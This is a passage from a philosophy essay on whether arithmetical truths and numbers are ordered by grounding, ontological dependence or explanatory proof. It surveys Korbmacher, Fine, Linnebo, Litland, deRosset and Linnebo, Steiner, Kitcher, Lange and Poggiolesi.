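We can show that the graph is acyclic by counting the logical words in each sentence, including the "not" in "≠". The whole sentence has eleven, "Some number below 10 is prime" has ten, the instance about 7 has nine, "7 is prime" has seven and "7 is below 10" has one. Every arrow leads from a sentence with fewer logical words to one with more, so no path can return to its starting point. The same sentence may appear at many places in the tree ("1 = 1" appears infinitely often), but merging its copies into one node cannot create a cycle, because the count still rises along each arrow.

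The roots are true equations, such as 2 + 3 = 5, and true negated equations, such as 2 × 3 ≠ 7. Using 2, 3 or 5 as the prime instead of 7 would have given a different tree. "Some number below 10 is prime" therefore has four separate full grounds at this step, much as either a match or lightning is enough to light the patch.

The report's opening example works the same way if we read "91 is not prime" as "91 is the product of two numbers greater than 1". The fact that 7 and 13 are two such numbers grounds this claim, and 7 × 13 = 91 is part of the ground of that fact. The rules therefore give the same direction as the ordinary explanation that 91 is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91.

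### A theory of all arithmetical truths

Korbmacher orders every arithmetical truth in this way. He starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for zero, successor ("plus one"), addition, multiplication and induction. He gives each sentence a code number, so that statements about numbers can also serve as statements about sentences. He then adds predicates for "is true" and "partially grounds".

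The new axioms make grounding irreflexive and transitive and restrict it to truths. Each logical word also has upward and downward axioms. Upward axioms give what a truth grounds. For example, if A is true, then A grounds "not not A". Downward axioms give what grounds a true compound, so that if "not not A" is true, then A grounds it. Further axioms make an equation true exactly when its two sides name the same number.

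Korbmacher proves that the theory is consistent and has the same arithmetical theorems as a theory built on arithmetical comprehension, an axiom equivalent to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. Korbmacher's theory can therefore prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this itself. The extra strength comes from the account of truth built into the axioms, while grounding sorts the truths into a hierarchy.

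The axioms guarantee arrows between a compound truth and its parts, but the consistency proof shows that they don't forbid arrows between unrelated truths. The proof replaces "A grounds B" with "A and B are both true, and A is logically simpler than B", and every axiom is still provable. On this reading, 0 = 0 grounds the truth that zero is not a successor, as does any other sufficiently simple truth. Korbmacher calls that grounding claim intuitively false and does not derive it from his axioms, but they don't rule it out.

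The model he then builds does forbid them. In it, one truth grounds another only if a grounding tree generated by the rules connects them. These trees can be infinitely wide, because a generalisation has infinitely many instances, but each has a finite height. Every truth in a tree is strictly simpler than those it grounds, so the order is stricter than Bolzano's, which only required a ground to be no more complex than its consequence.

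The theory covers only partial ground. A full ground can be an infinite set of truths, and there are more sets of sentences than numbers to code them. Korbmacher suggests that a theory of full ground would need predicates that take infinitely many terms, but leaves that for later work.

### Universal truths and their instances

Peano arithmetic has an axiom that zero is not the successor of any number. A student can use this axiom to prove that 58 ≠ 0. The grounding rule reverses this order, so that the axiom holds because of the infinitely many truths 1 ≠ 0, 2 ≠ 0, 3 ≠ 0 and so on.

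The same reversal occurs with other generalisations about numbers. A proof uses finitely many premises, and no finite list of instances implies a truth about all numbers. Mathematicians therefore must prove the general theorem another way, such as by induction, and can then deduce any instance from it.

In some cases, the deductive order also seems to be the explanatory one. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Many people would cite the general theorem to explain why this sum is a perfect square. But according to the grounding rule, the theorem holds partly because 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Both explanations could be right if "because" has two meanings, but a graph with both kinds of arrow would have a cycle, from the sum to the theorem and back.

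We could avoid the cycle by applying the rule only to some generalizations. If every coin in a drawer is Danish, this may well hold because the first coin is Danish, the second is Danish, and so on. But "Every number has a successor" seems to hold because of what numbers are. Both sentences have the same logical form, so if their grounds differ in kind, form alone no longer determines where the arrows go, and the rules lose their main appeal.

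Philosophers also dispute whether the instances of a generalisation are enough to ground it fully. Fine thinks that a full ground must include a further truth, that these are all the things in the domain. For example, that each of ten coins is Danish does not guarantee that every coin in the drawer is, since there might be an eleventh. No extra number could exist, so the instances of a generalisation about numbers do guarantee it, but this does not show that the further truth is unnecessary, because necessity is a poor guide to grounding. The further truth also looks like a generalisation itself ("every number is 0, or 1, or 2, ..."), so grounding it by the same rule may be circular.

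Work on how generalisations are grounded is still developing. *Truthmaker Semantics, Ground, and Generality* (Fine and deRosset 2024) extends an earlier semantics for the logic of ground to "some" and "every", and explores several ways of handling domains whose members can vary.

### Truths that seem to ground themselves

The argument that the arithmetical graph has no cycles depends on the fact that replacing a variable with a numeral adds no logical words, so an instance of a generalisation about numbers is always simpler than the generalisation. This isn't so for generalisations about propositions. "Some proposition is true" has instances of every degree of complexity, including one about the proposition that some proposition is true.

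Fine used cases of this kind to construct the puzzles of ground. *The puzzles of ground* (Lovett 2019) begins with two principles that are each hard to deny. The first is that a fact grounds the truth of the proposition that states it, so snow's being white grounds the truth of the proposition "snow is white". The second is that when a particular thing has a property, this grounds the fact that something has that property. For example, if a ball of snow is white, this grounds the fact that something is white.

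Let P be the proposition that some propositions are true. By the first principle, the fact that some propositions are true grounds the truth of P. But P is then itself a true proposition, so its truth grounds the fact that some propositions are true. The two facts ground each other, which violates asymmetry. If grounding is transitive, each also grounds itself.

Krämer (2013), in *A simpler puzzle of ground*, constructs a variant that relies on fewer of Fine's assumptions. It uses a quantifier whose variable takes the place of a whole sentence, as in "for some p, p", which means roughly that something is the case. This sentence is true and is one of its own instances, so by the rule for "some" it grounds itself. This argument needs no principle about truth.

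Rodriguez-Pereyra makes a more general attack in *Grounding is not a strict order*, arguing that grounding has none of the three formal properties. He counts truthmaking, the relation between a true proposition and what makes it true, as a kind of grounding. Socrates makes it true that Socrates exists. By the same principle, a proposition that states its own existence, if there is one, makes itself true. Two propositions that each state the other's existence make each other true. He gives parallel cases using truth, such as two propositions that each state that the other is true.

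One could reply that such propositions might not exist, or might not be true, since a proposition that states only its own truth can consistently be false. Rodriguez-Pereyra answers that he needs only a possible counterexample, because his opponents think grounding must be a strict order. They could insist that a truth about truth must ultimately depend on something else, which would make the proposition untrue. But then it is true that the proposition is untrue, and that truth seems to depend only on another fact about truth. His answer is effective against those who take asymmetry to be part of the concept of grounding, but less so against those who doubt that self-referring propositions are possible, since the absence of a contradiction doesn't establish that something could exist.

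His case against transitivity does not need self-reference. The fact that Socrates is white makes the proposition that Socrates is white true. That proposition, simply by being a proposition, makes it true that there are propositions. Yet Socrates's colour does not seem to make it true that there are propositions.

This counterexample matters less than the others for a logical graph. The graph's direct arrows must not form a cycle, but not every two-step path needs its own arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related repair. If grounding is not transitive, we can use it to define a transitive relation that links one fact to another whenever a chain of grounds leads from the first to the second.

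Defenders of asymmetry often argue that a ground must be more fundamental than what it grounds, and nothing is more fundamental than itself. Rodriguez-Pereyra replies that "more fundamental" means closer to something ungrounded. If every part of an object had smaller parts, and each whole were grounded in its parts, the chain of grounds would never end, so no member would be closer to the end than another. The same is true of circular chains, which also have no ungrounded member. This reply may work in general, but it does not apply to Korbmacher's hierarchy, where every chain ends at an equation or a negated equation after finitely many steps.

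### Ways to break the loops

Korbmacher avoids the puzzles by applying his predicates for truth and ground only to sentences of arithmetic, which contain neither predicate. "Some arithmetical sentence is true" therefore belongs one level up and is not an instance of itself. He announces a solution of this kind to Fine's puzzle for the second part of his work. Under this restriction, no sentence can generalise about truths at all levels, including its own, which is what "some propositions are true" appears to do.

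Another way to avoid the puzzle is to count facts more coarsely. If the fact that it is true that snow is white is the same as the fact that snow is white, neither grounds the other, and the first principle of the puzzle fails. But Krämer's variant does not use that principle. Counting facts coarsely also removes arrows that the logical rules require. Korbmacher points out that people who distinguish facts by what they concern in the world will usually say that "A or A" and A state the same fact, so A cannot ground "A or A". His own theory orders truths instead, and counts two truths as different whenever their sentences differ.

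We could instead divide facts more finely. Carrie Jenkins proposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that grounding relates facts under modes of presentation, or ways of thinking of them. A pain considered as a brain state might then ground the same pain considered as a feeling, although nothing grounds itself under a single mode. Fine similarly suggested that the proposition that states its own truth might ground itself "in another capacity". Rodriguez-Pereyra objects that Fine does not explain how this works and that his own example involves only one capacity.

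A revised logic could also keep all the rules and weaken irreflexivity. "Some propositions are true" has other grounds, such as the truth that 2 + 3 = 5, so the loop by which it grounds itself is redundant. The logic might permit such loops and ban loops with no outside support. This would handle Fine's puzzle and Krämer's, but it would have to treat Rodriguez-Pereyra's self-supporting truths as impossible.

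Finally, some philosophers accept the loops. In *Metaphysical interdependence*, Naomi Thompson argues that grounding is nonsymmetric, meaning that it sometimes runs both ways and sometimes does not. Everything might then be grounded in something else without an infinite descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from Graham Priest, in which the North Pole exists partly because the South Pole does, and vice versa. If such cases are genuine, calling a relation "grounding" doesn't guarantee that its arrows run only one way. For arithmetic, that guarantee has to come from the rules and the rising count of logical words.

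### One relation or several

Grounding theorists tend to cite the same few kinds of example: a disjunction and its true disjunct, a set and its members, a mind and a brain. Jessica Wilson, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, doubts that a single relation holds in all of them. She thinks that more specific relations provide the explanations, and that merely saying one thing grounds another explains little. Fine also recognises several kinds of grounding, including natural grounding, which interests scientists, and normative grounding, which interests ethicists. Other philosophers treat the specific relations as kinds of one general relation.

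Rodriguez-Pereyra's Socrates example suggests that arrows of different kinds in a logical graph may not form a single path. The example's first step concerns what makes a proposition true, its second concerns the existence of propositions, and the chain fails where the subject changes. A chain that used only the logical rules would avoid this problem, whether or not those rules describe the same relation that connects minds and brains.

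McSweeney, in *Debunking Logical Ground*, doubts even the logical cases. In logic textbooks, the truth value of "A or B" is computed from the truth values of A and B, not the other way round. McSweeney argues that our intuitions about logical ground track semantic relations like this one, which are not a kind of grounding, and that our knowledge of semantics can explain those intuitions. On this view, "A or B" comes after A only because of how a language assigns truth values to its sentences.

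The choice of basic vocabulary gives this suspicion some support. In the tree above, we defined "below" using addition and equality, so "7 is below 10" was downstream of an equation. We could instead take "below" as basic and define "x = y" as "x is not below y, and y is not below x". Then 7 + 3 = 10 would hold because 7 + 3 is not below 10 and 10 is not below 7 + 3, so equations would be downstream of truths about order. Since both vocabularies describe the same numbers, someone who thinks the arrows belong to arithmetic itself has to say which vocabulary is right, and the rules for logical words do not help with that choice.

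### Where the order stops

Once the vocabulary is fixed, the rules order truths by how they are built up from simpler ones. The rules assign no grounds to truths with no logical words, since these have no logical structure to break down. Someone multiplying by hand might work out 7 × 13 by adding 7 to 7 × 12, but the rules put no arrow between 7 × 12 = 84 and 7 × 13 = 91, and both are roots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that 2 + 3 = 5 seems open to explanation by facts about numbers or mathematical structures. If so, the explanation must come from outside the logic of ground.

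Truths about what programs return are compound, but the grounding rules rarely connect them to one another. In arithmetic, "this program returns 7336" becomes "some number codes a completed run of this program that ends in 7336". This is grounded in a truth about a particular code number, which is in turn grounded in equations about that number. If a second program reaches the same sum by a different method, the truth about its output has the same kind of grounds, but they concern a different run. The two truths may share some of the equations that ultimately ground them, but neither is built out of the other, so under the rules neither helps ground the other.

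## Whether mathematical objects depend on one another

The logic of ground does not explain equations such as 2 + 3 = 5, so any explanation must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the numbers themselves. One object depends ontologically on another if it needs the other in order to exist or to be what it is, as a hole in a sock depends on the sock. If numbers depended on one another in a fixed order, truths about them might follow the same order.

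### Socrates and his set

The obvious definition is that x depends on y if x could not exist without y. This works for a sock with a hole in it, since the sock could exist without the hole. But it makes Socrates and {Socrates}, the set containing only him, depend on each other, because neither could exist without the other. If numbers exist in every possible world, it also makes 3 and 4 depend on each other, and Socrates depend on both.

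Fine (1992), in *Essence and Modality*, argues against a common definition of essence, on which an object has a property essentially if it must have that property whenever it exists. By that definition Socrates essentially belongs to {Socrates}, since on standard views about sets he cannot exist without being a member of it. Fine thinks this is wrong, because we can understand what a person is without knowing which sets the person belongs to. Yet having Socrates as a member seems to be part of what {Socrates} is. The argument applies equally well to 2 and {2}, neither of which could have failed to exist.

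One might try to save the definition by counting only properties relevant to the object. Fine replies that membership connects Socrates and {Socrates} to each other, and nothing in the logic of the situation makes this connection relevant to the set but not to the man. To say that it is relevant only to the set, we must already know which of the two has it in its nature.

Fine proposes instead that we think of an essence as a definition. Just as we can define a word by stating what it means, we can define an object by stating what it is. One object then depends on another if its essence prevents it from existing without the other. The definition of {2}, "the set whose only member is 2", mentions 2, but the definition of 2 doesn't mention {2}, so the arrow runs from 2 to {2}. We can't recover this direction from necessary truths alone, because they include whatever follows from the natures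 of all objects together. Fine compares them to a list of everything believed by at least one member of a community, from which we couldn't work out what any one member believes.

The account must start from correct definitions, and facts about necessity do not determine which definitions are correct. Fine imagines two philosophers who agree about which minds and bodies must go with which persons. One thinks a mind and a body are abstractions from a person, and the other thinks a person and a mind are abstractions from a body. They would draw the arrow between the person and the body in opposite directions.

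Numbers raise the same question. Fine suspects that people who define the numeral "1" as "the successor of 0" are really thinking of a definition of the number. If we define the other numbers this way, 4 is the successor of 3 and depends on it. But we could also define 3 as the predecessor of 4. One reason not to do this for the natural numbers, which start at 0, is that 4 would then be the predecessor of 5, and so on, and we would never reach a number that we had already defined. The integers continue forever in both directions, so this reason for preferring successors disappears unless we give 0 a special place.

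Someone could also accept Fine's judgement about Socrates without accepting a special dependence relation. Jansson (2016) argues in *Explanatory Asymmetries, Ground, and Ontological Dependence* that such judgements concern what explains what relative to a theory. She holds that an explanation must use one of the theory's principles. In Newtonian mechanics, a net force of 10 newtons can explain why mass times acceleration equals 10 newtons, because the inference uses Newton's second law. Inferring the same result from "mass times acceleration equals 5 × 2 newtons" uses only arithmetic, so it is not a Newtonian explanation. Theories of sets have their own principles, such as that a set's members define it. If Jansson is right, the arrow from Socrates to his set comes from our theory of sets, and people with a different theory might have no reason to draw it.

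### Sets in stages

Most set theorists picture sets in a way that seems to put members first. On this picture, the iterative conception, we start with nothing and at each stage form every set whose members are already available. The first stage that contains anything has only the empty set, ∅. The next has ∅ and {∅}. The one after that has four sets:

∅, {∅}, {{∅}}, {∅, {∅}}

The next two stages have 16 and 65,536 sets. The stage after all the finite ones contains every set formed so far, and the process continues from there. No set can be a member of itself, because its members must be available before it is. There is also no set of all sets, which is how the iterative conception avoids the paradoxes of naive set theory.

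But nobody literally forms sets, so "before" needs another meaning. *Iteration and Dependence Again* (Incurvati 2025) describes how philosophers replaced talk of construction with talk of dependence, which many now explain using Fine's account of essence. On this reading, a set comes after its members because it depends on them. Every set belongs to some stage because of the formal properties of dependence, in particular that nothing depends on itself and that every chain of dependence ends.

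Incurvati defends a more modest reading. On his view, sets are the objects we get by repeatedly applying the operation "set of", and we should accept this conception because it does better than its rivals. He neither asserts nor denies that sets depend on their members. He also cites a theorem about axioms that define the stages using membership alone and state that every set belongs to a stage. According to the theorem, the only models of the second-order version of these axioms are the stages of the hierarchy. We can therefore describe the hierarchy without mentioning dependence. "Prior" could just mean "at a lower stage", as page 3 of a book comes before page 4 even if nothing on page 4 relies on page 3.

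Someone can therefore accept standard set theory without accepting that sets depend on their members. This does not refute the dependence reading, whose defenders want to explain why sets form a hierarchy as well as describe it. Some conceptions of set, including one that Incurvati has studied, also allow a set whose only member is itself, and such a set depends on itself if sets depend on their members.

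### Numbers as positions

Set theorists can represent the natural numbers as sets in many ways. *Structuralism and its Ontology* (Gasser 2015) gives the usual example, in which 2 is {∅, {∅}} in John von Neumann's version and {{∅}} in Ernst Zermelo's. Both versions give the same arithmetic. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that numbers are not sets, since nothing favours one choice over the others, and that they are not objects of any kind.

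Structuralists, by contrast, hold that a number is an object, but only a position in a structure, with no nature beyond its relations to the other positions. The number 2 is the second position in the natural-number structure and 6 is the sixth. As Stewart Shapiro puts it, "neither number is independent of the other".

Linnebo (2008), in *Structuralism and the notion of dependence*, argues that claims like this matter more to structuralism than most people recognise. He distinguishes two of them:

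Each object in a structure depends on every other object in it.

Each object depends on the structure to which it belongs.

Both conflict with the dependence reading of sets, on which {2} depends on 2 but not vice versa, and neither depends on the whole hierarchy. As a compromise, Linnebo holds that structuralists are right about some mathematical objects and wrong about others. Incurvati points out that structuralists could instead adopt his modest reading and still hold that all sets depend on one another.

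Philosophers have also disagreed about what "depends" means in these claims. Pedersen (2022), in *Perspectives on Structuralism*, reports that for Linnebo, a depends on b if individuating a requires individuating b. She objects that this seems to concern how we tell objects apart more than how the objects are. John Wigglesworth instead uses grounding, and holds that a structure fully grounds its objects while the objects partially ground each other. Pedersen prefers a relation that Edmund Husserl called foundation, partly because it can run in both directions. She regards cycles of dependence as a benefit because they fit the structuralist picture of numbers, but they count against foundation for anyone who wants an acyclic graph.

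Gasser doubts that structuralists can say what a number's nature is. It can't consist of all the number's necessary properties, because numbers are necessarily abstract and being abstract is not a relation between positions. Structuralists could treat "nature" as a basic notion and say that a number's nature contains only its structural relations. But we would expect different objects to have different natures, and the two square roots of −1, i and −i, have exactly the same structural relations. If we swap every complex number with its mirror image across the real axis, i and −i trade places and all the addition and multiplication facts stay the same.

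### Truths that have grounds only together

*Bicollective Ground* (Litland 2018) uses i and −i to argue for an unusual kind of grounding. Litland calls a truth wholly structural if it remains the same truth under every rearrangement of the objects that preserves the structure. A structuralist who accepts grounding should hold that every mathematical truth is either wholly structural or has wholly structural grounds. But no wholly structural truth could ground the existence of i in particular, because nothing structural distinguishes i from −i.

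The pair is different, because we can describe it structurally as the two square roots of −1. Litland therefore proposes that structural truths ground "i exists" and "−i exists" together, without grounding either separately. He compares this to a brick wall, where the lower row as a whole supports the upper row as a whole. But the two bricks beneath a single upper brick take up more room than is needed to support it, and in that sense they are not its own support.

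A structuralist could also say that "i exists" and "−i exists" have exactly the same grounds. Litland considers a theory that identifies a truth with the set of states that would make it true. On that theory, truths with the same grounds are identical, so these two would be the same truth. He calls this absurd, but he doesn't rest his case on it, because he thinks the theory has other faults, such as being unable to distinguish immediate from mediate grounds.

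Structuralists can avoid circles by grounding truths together. They can replace the arrows back and forth between a truth about i and a truth about −i with a single arrow from a structural truth to both. But then neither truth has a direct arrow of its own, so the graph gives no rule for changing one without changing the other.

Litland's argument does not carry over directly to the natural numbers. The only way to rearrange them while preserving the order 0, 1, 2, 3, ... is to leave each number where it is. Every truth about them is therefore wholly structural by his definition, including "3 exists" and "4 exists", and his thesis requires no further grounds for either. A structuralist could still claim that the structure grounds the existence of all the numbers together, but would need a different argument for that claim.

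### Numbers from matching

If every fork on a table has one knife beside it and no knives are left over, we can tell that there are as many knives as forks without counting either. More generally, according to Hume's Principle, the number of Fs is the number of Gs if and only if we can match the Fs one to one with the Gs. Abstractionists in the philosophy of mathematics hope to obtain the numbers from such matchings.

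The number of knives is the number of forks if and only if the knives can be matched one to one with the forks, but an "if and only if" has no direction. Gottlob Frege thought that the two sides divide up the same content in different ways, and Agustín Rayo holds that they require the same things of the world. deRosset and Linnebo (2023), in *Abstraction and grounding*, disagree because only the statement about numbers requires numbers to exist. They propose that when a matching exists, it grounds the identity of the numbers, so the numbers are the same because the knives match the forks.

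They then build up the natural numbers. A collection always matches itself, and they suggest that this grounds the existence of its number. If we allow an empty collection, it matches itself, so 0 exists. The collection containing only 0 matches itself, so 1 exists. The collection of 0 and 1 matches itself, so 2 exists, and so on. Those who dislike the empty collection can begin with any object. For example, Joe Biden by himself gives the number 1, Biden and the number 1 together give 2, and so on.

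The same approach can ground facts about the order of the numbers. If we have three knives and four forks and remove one fork, the remaining forks match the knives. This fact about cutlery grounds the fact that 3 immediately precedes 4, without relying on any prior fact about 3 or 4. The approach therefore goes further than the logical rules, which don't ground such simple truths in anything else.

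Some abstraction principles lead to contradictions, including one that Frege adopted. deRosset and Linnebo try to exclude such principles by requiring, roughly, that the grounds of a new object involve only objects already introduced. This requirement also prevents circular grounding among the numbers. Without it, the numbers 4, 5 and 6, which are three things that match themselves, could ground the existence of 3, even though 3 helped to ground the existence of 4.

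### Is 3 upstream of 4?

Von Neumann's sets put 3 upstream of 4 if sets depend on their members, because each number is the set of all smaller numbers:

0, 1, 2 and 3 → 4

In Zermelo's version, each number has only its predecessor as a member, so 2 is upstream of 4 only by way of 3:

2 → 3 → 4

The second arrow is easy to reverse. If we keep Zermelo's sets but swap the ones that represent 3 and 4, the new 4 is a member of the new 3, so the arrow runs from 4 to 3. This choice is ugly, but every theorem of arithmetic is still true as long as we adjust "successor", addition and multiplication to match.

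Structuralists who accept both of Linnebo's claims need arrows in both directions between 3 and 4, as well as arrows to each from the structure. If they keep only the claim about the structure, they get a graph without a cycle, in which neither number is upstream of the other:

3 ← Structure → 4

Abstraction from the empty collection gives 3 a place upstream of 4:

3 exists → 0, 1, 2 and 3 match themselves → 4 exists

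But four forks also match themselves, and this seems enough for 4 to exist, whether or not anyone has introduced 3. Any three of the forks likewise seem enough for 3 to exist. Both numbers then depend on the forks, and neither depends on the other. deRosset and Linnebo note that the fact that the number of forks exists may not be the same as the fact that 4 exists. If the phrase "the number of forks" merely picks out an object, the facts are the same. They find it more plausible that the facts differ, since one involves forks, but then they still need to explain what grounds the pure fact that 4 exists.

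Everyone in this dispute accepts that 3 + 1 = 4 and that 3 is less than 4. Proving more theorems of arithmetic would not settle which graph to draw, since the theorems hold whichever account of numbers is right. Gasser hopes mathematical practice will help more. He argues that the best version of structuralism would count a property as essential if it matters to mathematicians, and he looks for non-structural properties that do. One of his examples is Kurt Gödel, who used the iterative conception to argue for new axioms about sets. Incurvati replies that the passages Gasser quotes are about how far the stages continue, and contain no evidence that Gödel thought sets depend on their members.

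Suppose we accepted one of these philosophies and put smaller numbers upstream of larger ones. This would order the numbers, but not yet the truths about them. It would not follow, for instance, that 4 is even because 3 is odd. The order would also be a poor guide to how programs depend on one another. Logicians often code programs as numbers, and longer programs usually get larger numbers. A predictor's program would therefore be upstream of the agent's whenever its number was smaller, even if the two programs were unrelated. A programmer could then reverse the arrow by adding a long comment to the predictor's program, which would increase its number without changing its predictions.

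## Proofs that explain, and who agrees that they do

Even if we agreed on an order among the numbers, it would not give us an order among the truths about them. Proofs connect truths directly, and many mathematicians say that some proofs show why a theorem holds while others show only that it does. If the explanatory proofs never form a circle, we could draw an arrow from each one's premises to its conclusion, which would place some theorems before others.

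The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of what makes a proof explanatory into two groups. On an externalist theory, an explanatory proof follows a dependence between mathematical facts that exists whether or not anyone understands the proof. On an internalist theory, a proof explains because of its place in a body of beliefs, or because of the understanding it produces. If the arrows in a logical graph depend on the reader's beliefs or understanding, the same arrow could point in one direction for an agent and in the other for her predictor.

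### Swapping one number for another

Mark Steiner proposed the oldest current theory of explanatory proof in 1978. He wanted to explain a mathematical object's behaviour by deducing it from the object's nature. A thing's nature is commonly defined as the properties it must have, but he could not use this definition because 2, for example, must have all of its arithmetical properties. He therefore used characterising properties, which are unique to an object within some family of similar objects. An explanatory proof must rely on such a property, and it must be evident that the theorem fails or changes when we replace the object with another member of the family.

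Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, describe one of Steiner's examples, a proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b, so a² = 2b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in the prime factorisation of a square, so 2 occurs an even number of times in that of a² and, because of the extra 2, an odd number of times in that of 2b². A number has only one prime factorisation, so a² and 2b² cannot be equal.

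If we replace 2 with 3, the same argument works when we count 3s. If we replace it with 4, the extra factor contributes two 2s, so both counts are even and there is no contradiction, since √4 is 2. In general, √n is irrational exactly when some prime occurs an odd number of times in n. Steiner does not consider the more familiar proof explanatory, which takes a/b in lowest terms and shows that a and b would both have to be even.

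Steiner's direction is supposed to lie in the mathematics, but swapping the number does not supply it. The swap leaves the factorisation of 2 unchanged, so it is not an intervention. We just turn to another number, which has a different factorisation and a different square root. In a table of the whole numbers with one column for "some prime occurs an odd number of times" and another for "the square root is irrational", the columns would match, and we could read either from the other. The arrow from factorisation to irrationality comes from the decision to characterise 2 by its factorisation, and 2 has many other properties that no other whole number shares, such as being an even prime. Steiner left the notion of a family undefined, so his theory gives no way to choose among them.

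Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on the context. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu later presented a proof from real analysis that working mathematicians regard as explanatory but that does not fit Steiner's conditions.

### Fewer patterns of argument

Philip Kitcher's theory starts from the statements that an ideal scientific community accepts, which can be organised in many ways by deriving some from others. The best organisation derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and the patterns must be stringent enough that they do not fit just anything. A derivation is explanatory if it belongs to the best organisation.

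This theory gives the arrows a direction only if one organisation is best. Kitcher assumed that one is, which the encyclopedia calls an idealisation. Over the usual weak base theory, for example, arithmetical comprehension and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem imply each other. An organisation that starts from the axiom and another that starts from the theorem might use equally few patterns, and then neither statement would be upstream of the other. Even if one organisation were best, the direction would depend on what else the community accepts, though not on any one person's beliefs. A new theorem in some other field could make a different organisation best and reverse an arrow between two old results.

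Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's theory on real closed fields, which are number systems that share the elementary algebra of the real numbers. A transfer theorem guarantees that any elementary algebraic statement true of the real numbers is true of every real closed field. A mathematician can therefore prove such a statement for the real numbers, using calculus if that helps, and transfer the result. Gregory Brumfiel refused to do this in a 1979 book on the subject. He thought that, except in the case of the real numbers, such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". Hafner and Mancosu compared three methods of proof in this area and found that the theory's ranking of their explanatory power conflicts with mathematicians' judgements. This is a problem for Kitcher only if those judgements are the right test, and Brumfiel called his own objection philosophical.

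### Symmetry and simplicity

Marc Lange doubts that all explanatory proofs have something in common. He starts with a striking feature of a theorem and asks whether a proof traces it to a similar feature of the set-up. One of his main examples is d'Alembert's theorem about polynomial equations with real coefficients. It states that if a + bi is a solution of such an equation, where i is a square root of −1, then so is a − bi. For instance, the equation x² − 4x + 13 = 0 has the solutions 2 + 3i and 2 − 3i.

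We can prove this by calculation. Putting a + bi for x in x² − 4x + 13 gives

(a² − b² − 4a + 13) + (2ab − 4b)i

For a solution, both brackets must equal 0. Changing b to −b doesn't change the first bracket and reverses the sign of the second, so both are still 0. The same happens with every polynomial with real coefficients, because even powers of b always end up in the first bracket and odd powers in the second. Lange complains that brute-force proofs make a theorem look "like an accident of algebra", as quoted in Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange’s theory of explanation*.

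The proof that Lange prefers uses the symmetry between i and −i. Swapping the two preserves every sum and product, and it leaves the real coefficients as they were. The true equation (2 + 3i)² − 4(2 + 3i) + 13 = 0 therefore turns into another true equation, (2 − 3i)² − 4(2 − 3i) + 13 = 0. The solutions come in pairs because the arithmetic has a mirror image. As a graph:

2 + 3i is a solution ← The symmetry of i and −i → 2 − 3i is a solution

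Neither solution depends on the other, just as neither twin's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the other's when both run the same algorithm. The arrows out of the symmetry are harder to defend, because the symmetry can be derived from d'Alembert's theorem as easily as the theorem can be derived from the symmetry. Applied to x² + 1 = 0, the theorem implies that −i is a solution because i is, so (−i)² = −1. That is all we need to check that swapping i and −i preserves multiplication, and the swap obviously preserves addition. Lange can answer that the symmetry belongs to the set-up and the pairing of solutions to the result, but which facts count as the set-up depends on where a textbook begins. Otávio Bueno and Vivanco question whether the feature that Lange isolates is a symmetry at all, and suggest that the proof depends on some other feature of the structure.

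Simplicity works in a similar way. On a calculator keypad, type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal, in either direction, and then type them again backwards. One of the sixteen possible results is 147741. All sixteen are divisible by 37, and we could prove this by dividing each of them in turn. But the three digits are always equally spaced, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d, and the six-digit number is then

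1221 × (91a + 10d)

Since 1221 is 33 × 37, the number is divisible by 37. The theorem is simple, and this proof derives it from a simple feature that all sixteen numbers share. By Lange's standard, this proof explains the result, unlike the sixteen separate divisions. The divisions fit the grounding rule for "every" better, because they establish each instance.

Lange also thinks that some theorems have no explanation. For example, the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4. Nothing about this is striking, so in his view it makes no sense to ask for a reason beyond a proof. But a feature has to strike somebody, so although the symmetry is in the mathematics, whether it explains anything depends partly on what people notice. The Intellectual Mathematics critic agrees with Lange about brute force but would characterise the better proofs by their "cognisability", which would make the difference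 between proofs depend entirely on the reader.

### From simple concepts to complex ones

In Francesca Poggiolesi's theory, a proof written out in a formal system is explanatory only if conceptual complexity increases from the assumptions to the theorem. This criterion is based on conceptual grounding, a relation that orders truths by the concepts they involve. Her account of grounding descends from Bolzano's theory but has a stricter rule about complexity.

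Perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, give a simple example. The smaller divisors of 6 are 1, 2 and 3, and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so 6 is perfect. This argument moves from sums and divisors to a concept defined in terms of them. The reverse argument, from the premise that 6 is perfect to the conclusion that its smaller divisors add up to 6, is also valid, but it does not explain its conclusion because it moves from a more complex concept to simpler ones.

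The direction of the proof depends on how "prime" is defined. School textbooks define a prime as a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, and may then prove that whenever a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Algebra textbooks usually take the property about products as the definition and prove that such a number has no divisors other than 1 and itself. The two proofs run in opposite directions, yet each goes from the simpler concept to the more complex one, judged by its own book's definition. The direction is part of the mathematics if one definition captures what primes really are, but it comes from how people have organised their concepts if both are just ways of introducing a word.

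Many famous proofs also use concepts that the theorem does not mention. An example is the modern proof that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. It associates each equation with a group, a structure that records which rearrangements of the solutions preserve the algebraic relations between them, and shows that such a formula can solve the equation only if its group has a certain property. Christopher Pincock proposes that explanatory proofs use more abstract entities than the ones the theorem is about. If groups are conceptually more complex than equations, the premises here seem more complex than the conclusion, and Pincock and Poggiolesi would disagree about a standard example of an explanation.

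A looser theory avoids this difficulty by dropping the comparison of concepts. On this view, an explanatory proof follows a chain of facts in which each fact determines the next, and it lets the reader answer the question "why?" at every link. The links can cross from one branch of mathematics to another. Take number systems in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, which mathematicians call fields. Arithmetic on a clock with five hours is a field in which 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. In a field of characteristic 0, adding 1s together never gives 0. Such a field is always infinite, and one explanation uses the fact that it contains a copy of the fractions:

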